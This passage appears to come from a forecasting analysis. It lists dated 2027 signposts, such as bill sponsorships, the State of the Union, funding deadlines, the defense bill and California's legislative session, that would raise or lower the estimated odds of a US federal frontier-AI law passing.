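- January 3 to January 31: Members introduce their bills. Jay Obernolte's name on Trahan's revised bill, or five Republican sponsors for a Senate version, should raise the estimate, because Senate passage normally requires Republican votes. A weaker filibuster would make passage much likelier but a law only slightly likelier.
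- February or early March: Trump would normally give his State of the Union address. If he asks Congress for a national AI standard, the estimate should rise considerably, since he would then have a reason to want a bill. Another speech about a hoax should lower it.
- February to March 31: Government funding will probably run out again, if Congress passes a stopgap in December. New money for the AI testing office would be a small positive sign, showing that Trump can accept an AI provision inside a larger bill.
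- Mid-April: Jeffries' first 100 days end. By then Trump should have vetoed some bills and, if his own prediction is right, begun to make deals. A signed compromise on any major subject should raise the estimate. So should an override attempt that attracts close to 30 House Republicans or 11 Republican senators, because it would show that the election had weakened his hold on them.
- April 30: Hashim's "first few months" will be over. If neither chamber has voted on a frontier bill, his timing was wrong. This should lower the estimate for 2027 only a little, because that schedule was always ambitious.
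- May to July: The Armed Services Committees write the defense bill. An AI testing provision with Republican votes in both committees should raise the estimate. The White House's formal statement on the bill will matter more than Trump's posts, and silence about the provision would be encouraging.
- End of July: Congress usually leaves for its August recess. If no Senate committee has approved a frontier bill by then, the estimate should fall, since spending bills will take up much of the autumn and the 2028 presidential campaign will give both parties more reason to keep the issue than to settle it.
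- Mid-September: California's legislature finishes its session. Strict new duties for AI developers would make companies want a federal standard more, but Democrats would also have more to lose by preempting state law. This should change the estimate only slightly unless companies start offering concessions.
- September 30: The fiscal year and the FDA's authority to collect drug and device fees both end. AI provisions in a final package should raise the estimate for those provisions. Another short stopgap would mostly postpone the decision.
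- December: Negotiators should publish the final defense bill. If it contains no significant AI rule and no separate bill has passed the Senate, the chance of a major law before Trump leaves office should fall sharply, because only an election year and a few weeks after it would remain.
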